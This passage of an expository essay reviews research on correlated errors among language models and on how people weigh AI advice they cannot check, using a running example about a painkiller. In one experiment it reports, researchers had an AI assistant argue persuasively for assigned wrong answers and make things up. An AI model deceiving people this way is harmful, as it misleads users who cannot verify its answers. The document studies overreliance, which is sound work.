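In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. For n models with an average correlation of ρ, the formula is n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Kohli's nine models came from seven families and judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their average correlation was 0.391, so they were worth 9/4.13 = 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 2.6.

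When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Unanimity was still good evidence, since a typical model was right on only about 68% of all questions. "Right" in this test meant matching the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' errors are debatable.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Confidence does not reliably reveal shared errors either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, though the sample was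 small.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) takes a more favourable view, arguing that agreement between independently trained models can select answers better than a model trained to grade reasoning, but it identifies low correlation between the models' errors as the decisive condition. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose models that better meet this condition. They measured how much space was saved by compressing two models' replies to unrelated questions together rather than separately. Models with less in common by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability.

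The woman still benefits from a second opinion. If the two chatbots' errors have a correlation between 0.26 and 0.46, two "yes" answers raise her probability to between 0.94 and 0.96, which is enough for her to take the tablet. The pair is worth 0.19 to 0.27 to her instead of 0.36. This assumes that questions about drug interactions resemble the benchmarks, which none of these studies tested.

### What a high score establishes

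A high peer-prediction score shows that two sources' answers both depend on something that varies from question to question. This means the sources are not guessing independently, and neither gives the same answer to every question. The score does not show what the answers depend on, which could be the facts, a common misconception or the spelling of a name.

The score establishes much more if the sources' errors are independent. The two sources' answers are then linked only through the facts, so neither source's answers can carry more information about the other's than about the facts. In the running example, the sources share 0.320 bits, which is a lower limit on the information each carries about the facts (0.531 bits). A receiver could establish this limit without checking any answers, but she would still need to find out whether the sources are usually right or usually wrong, since the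 score would be the same in either case.

She also cannot learn from the score whether the errors are independent. To find out, she needs many questions with known answers. On 100 such questions, two sources with q = 0.9 would both be wrong about once on average if their errors were independent, and between four and five times if the correlation were 0.4. Chance could easily hide that difference, so measuring how far two sources share their errors takes more checking than measuring how reliable each one is.

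## Whether people decide better with AI answers they cannot check

Real people often give AI answers too much or too little weight, whereas the woman with the headache has mostly weighed them correctly so far. Even someone who weighs them correctly may make worse decisions with AI advice than without it.

### Advice that discourages checking

Suppose the woman is 95% sure that the painkiller is safe. She can ring the night pharmacist, who is always right, but ringing reduces her payoff by 0.3. With the usual payoffs, she averages 0.5 if she takes the tablet without checking and 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65 if she rings first, so she rings.

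Now suppose she first asks a chatbot with q = 0.9. A "yes" raises her probability to 0.994. Taking the tablet is then worth 0.94 to her and ringing first is worth only 0.69, so she takes it without ringing. A "no" lowers her probability to 0.679, and she rings. The table shows what happens to 1,000 women in her position.

| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the pharmacist | 1,000 | 140 |
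| Safe tablets taken | 950 | 950 |
| Dangerous tablets taken | 0 | 5 |
| Payoff before the cost of calls | 950 | 905 |
| Payoff after the cost of calls | 650 | 863 |

The women are better off overall with the chatbot, but five of them take a dangerous tablet that the pharmacist would have warned them about. Good's theorem that free evidence never hurts still holds, because it concerns how well off the women are overall, which is the last row. Each woman could have ignored the chatbot and rung the pharmacist anyway, but she preferred to save the call. A doctor who cared only about which tablets the women took would conclude from the row above that the chatbot did harm.

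Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study this difference in *Does AI Help or Harm?*. They judge a decision without subtracting the cost of reaching it, because that cost is often private and hard for others to observe. In their model, a person receives AI advice and then chooses a further test of any strength. The cost of a test depends on how much it is expected to reduce the person's uncertainty.

Let G(p) be the average quality of a receiver's final decision if she starts from probabilities p and buys the tests that suit her best. Advice moves her from p to one of several possible new starting points, which average out to p. It lowers the average quality of her decisions if the average of G over the new points is below G(p). Some advice does this if and only if G is not convex.

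Chen and colleagues prove that G is always convex for yes-or-no questions. The reason is easiest to see with only two acts. The receiver keeps testing until her probability is either low enough to reject an act or high enough to choose it, and these thresholds do not depend on her starting probability. Advice can move her probability past a threshold, but it can't make her stop testing before she reaches one. The theorem does not cover the woman with the headache, who can only buy a whole phone call at a fixed price.

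When there are three possible answers, even perfectly accurate advice can do harm. In one example, a patient has a mild illness with probability 0.3, a severe one with probability 0.1, and a condition that makes treatment dangerous with probability 0.6. Treatment is worth 1 in mild cases, 3 in severe cases and −3 in the rest. Without AI, the doctor orders tests and then treats 86% of severe cases, 44% of mild cases and 1% of patients for whom treatment is dangerous. These decisions are worth 0.364 per patient before subtracting 0.244 for the tests.

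Now an AI system tells the doctor, without error, whether a case is severe. The doctor treats every severe case. Among the other patients, the dangerous condition is twice as common as the mild illness and tests are no longer worth their cost, so the doctor neither tests nor treats them. The decisions are now worth 0.300, 17.6% less than before, because the mild cases go untreated. But the doctor no longer pays for tests, so the payoff after testing costs rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

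Chen and colleagues use a different formula for the cost of tests and find an example in which advice also lowers the payoff after costs, by 21.1%. Good's theorem assumes that a message does not change the available acts, but here the cost of a test depends on the doctor's current probabilities, so advice can make the same test more expensive.

Better advice does not always reduce the harm. In another example, decisions are worth 5.36 without advice, 4.42 with rough advice and 5.72 with advice that reveals everything. An AI system that is gradually improving could therefore make decisions worse before it makes them better.

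### People who count the same evidence twice

The people in that model reason perfectly, but Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, consider people who ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. The woman would make this mistake if she read on a website that the painkiller was safe and then treated a chatbot's "yes" as independent confirmation, when the chatbot had copied it from the same website.

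In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity and loses the square of the error. The person and the AI each average a number of equally noisy clues, and λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The precision of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let τ₀ be the precision of the prior, τ_H that of the person's clues and τ_A that of the AI's. Someone who knows these precisions but assumes that no clues overlap has an average loss of

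1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the loss there would be if the clues really were separate, and the second is the loss the overlap adds. Without the AI, the loss is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), so the AI always helps if λ is below one half. If λ is higher, the AI helps only if τ_A is above (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). The table uses τ₀ = τ_H = 1 and λ = 2/3, so the AI needs a precision above 0.667 to help.

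| Precision of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Both, ignoring overlap | Both, used ideally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.449 | 0.400 |

Amin and colleagues prove that, for squared error and some similar losses, a person's gain from AI equals what an ideal reasoner would gain from it minus a penalty for misusing it. In the first row this is 0.0094 − 0.0198 = −0.0104, so the person would do better without the AI. In the last row, the AI has all the person's clues and some others, and the person would do best by copying it.

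They conclude that AI will eventually improve enough to do better alone than with a person's help. This conclusion depends on people never learning to allow for the overlap.

### What AI adds to the information people already use

How much an AI system helps a person depends on what information that person already has, as well as on the system's accuracy. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. But the AI may add almost nothing if it relies on the same X-ray as an expert doctor.

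Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure what AI adds to the information people already use. Let D be a person's own decisions and V the AI's answers. R(D) is the highest average payoff available to an ideal reasoner who sees only D, and R(D, V) is the highest available to one who sees both. The AI's *complementary value* is

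R(D, V) − R(D)

The idea is that any information a person uses will affect their decisions. If those decisions already reflect everything useful in the AI's answers, the difference is zero.

To test the measure, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to guess the prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with an AI model's estimate. They compared two models with almost the same average error, 14.3% and 14.5%. The first model used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised so people couldn't interpret them, while the second used only facts people could interpret. By the measure, the first model could remove 4.61 percentage points of error beyond the best use of people's own guesses, and the second only 2.00.

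The actual difference was much smaller. The first model reduced people's errors by 6.24 points and the second by 5.96. The gap grew when the researchers added an explanation that highlighted where the model had information that people lacked, with reductions of 6.94 points for the first model and 5.31 for the second. For the first model, an ordinary explanation of how each fact affected the estimate was no better than none. The new explanation seems to have helped only when the model had enough to add, since the second model's result with it was below that model's average. The researchers had also created the missing information themselves, so the gain may be smaller in ordinary use.

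Guo and colleagues also applied the measure to an earlier experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information. People's own judgments contained 15%, and the judgments they made with the AI's help contained 30%, less than half of the value in the AI's predictions.

Explanations might help people use more of the information in an AI's answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation computed from the AI's input and prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. In Blackwell's terms, the explanation is a garbling of what she has. It can still help a real person by saving work, just as giving someone the prime factors of a number saves them from having to compute them.

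A reanalysis of two earlier studies measured how much explanations had helped. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points. Because the confidence intervals overlap, much of the gain may have had nothing to do with which words were highlighted. When people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, the effect of explanations ranged from a 2-point drop in accuracy to a 1-point gain. Most of these explanations added almost no relevant information to what people's own judgments already reflected.

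Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only if it lets them check the AI's recommendation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman disagree, because an explanation could also help by showing that the AI is unreliable, so people would rely on their own information instead. This seems right in principle, but someone has to learn which explanations go with unreliable answers, and that requires cases where the truth is known.

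### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice an unreliable source. Undergraduates answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They did about as well as if they had guessed. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes per question.

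The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students got no feedback. The third had 420 students and assigned feedback at random. Its fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Some of these students saw a one-line hint with the assistant's answer instead of having a conversation.

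The table shows how many students adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Feedback | Assistant had been right | Mixed | Assistant had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conversation, unsure student | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. Conversation, unsure student | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. Conversation, confident student | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3. Conversation, confident student | No | 38% | – | 48% |
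| 3. One-line hint, confident student | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3. One-line hint, confident student | No | 19% | – | 16% |

When students got no feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The 10-point difference in the third experiment could easily be due to chance. The students' trust started high, even though the instructions had warned them that the assistant might not always be correct, and fell only when they saw it make mistakes.

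Even with feedback, students in the first experiment adopted an assistant's answer 61% of the time when that assistant had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the students would have switched by guessing, because they were unsure of their original answers.

Conversations also made students more confident without making them more accurate. On the fifth question in the first experiment, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The assistant was right in about half of these conversations, so accuracy could have risen if students had been able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. But they adopted 76% of the right answers and 82% of the wrong ones.

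Students did better on questions they had felt sure about. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the assistant had a track record, students who disagreed with it adopted its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. If right and wrong answers were equally common, a student who adopted the assistant's answer would be right 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.57) = 60% of the time. People's own knowledge therefore helps them check an answer somewhat, but they tend to ask about things they do not know.

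These results probably overstate the danger of ordinary mistakes, since the researchers had told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible. A chatbot that is wrong by accident may give weaker arguments. The questions were also unusually hard, and the students faced no consequences like the woman's. But the experiments show that people can have several conversations with a bad source without learning that it is bad.

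### Aids to checking and aids to persuasion

An aid helps people check answers if it makes them more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. If it makes them more likely to accept both, it may only be making the answers more convincing. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the assistant's arguments made wrong answers more convincing. The final answer was always wrong, and 42% of students adopted it after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint.

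Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three aids in an experiment with 162 people. Each person judged 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and the third saw an explanation by an AI model.

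People who saw the full article accepted 71.5% of the answers, those who saw paragraphs accepted 64.7%, and those who saw AI explanations accepted 86.5%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the groups would have differed greatly in how many errors they caught.

| Aid | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Payoff at the woman's stakes |
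|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 74% | −0.08 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 81% | 0.07 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 40% | −0.92 |

The last column uses the woman's payoffs, with accepting an answer in place of taking the tablet. It shows that similar accuracy can have very different consequences, though people might be more careful with such stakes. With explanations, people rejected hardly any right answers, which, for accuracy, made up for most of the wrong answers they accepted. At the woman's stakes, accepting those wrong answers would matter far more.

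Compared with the paragraphs, the explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by 40. They also raised trust in the AI that produced the answers, from 4.3 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. But people did not trust the explanations themselves any more than the paragraphs, and they felt equally confident in their judgments whichever aid they had.

This is not a fair test of every AI explanation. Irons and colleagues told people that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked the model to justify the answer. It still sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. A model asked to look for mistakes might have helped more. They also cite fact-checking research in which people relied too much on AI explanations. Giving people the case for and against a claim reduced this overreliance but didn't eliminate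 it. In another study they cite, phrases expressing uncertainty lowered people's trust in an AI system and made people more accurate.

Extracts from a source can also mislead by leaving out something important. When an answer was a list or a summary, people were most accurate when they had the full article. Likewise, the woman could not confirm a "yes" from three reassuring paragraphs in her leaflets.

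### What tasks with known answers can show

All these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers knew, because they needed those answers to score people's decisions. Estimating the complementary value of an AI system also requires cases with known outcomes. It is therefore unclear how well the results apply to questions that nobody can yet check.

These results from students apply best to the receiver's behaviour. A student without feedback is in much the same position as someone asking a question that nobody can answer, because neither can check the answer they are given. The researchers have an answer key, but this doesn't affect the student's reasoning. So if a fluent but wrong argument can convince most students, people should not treat being convinced as good evidence on harder questions either.

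The students learned the truth right after each decision, but Jones and colleagues note that people who take financial or dietary advice may wait years for the result. Someone who follows career advice and doesn't get a job may never know whether the advice was to blame. Some historical and political questions never get a clear answer. People therefore probably adjusted their trust better in the experiments with feedback than they would in many of the cases that matter most.

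Of these results, those on aids to checking apply least to answers that people cannot yet check. People could catch errors in the extracted answers because the articles contained the correct ones. Nobody can yet look up whether a new bridge will stand for fifty years, so the closest equivalent would be evidence about its materials and design, which takes expertise to judge.

Tasks with known answers also reveal little about how often an AI system will be wrong on tasks without them. Irons and colleagues chose the rate of wrong answers in the experiment with the articles. The AI model's own 15 answers had all been right, so they had it write plausible wrong ones. On a question beyond human knowledge, an AI system might make mistakes that no researcher would think to invent.

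Researchers could partly solve this problem by testing people and AI systems on questions about the near future. They would record people's decisions before anyone knows the answer and score them once it arrives. This only works for questions whose answers arrive soon enough to be useful.
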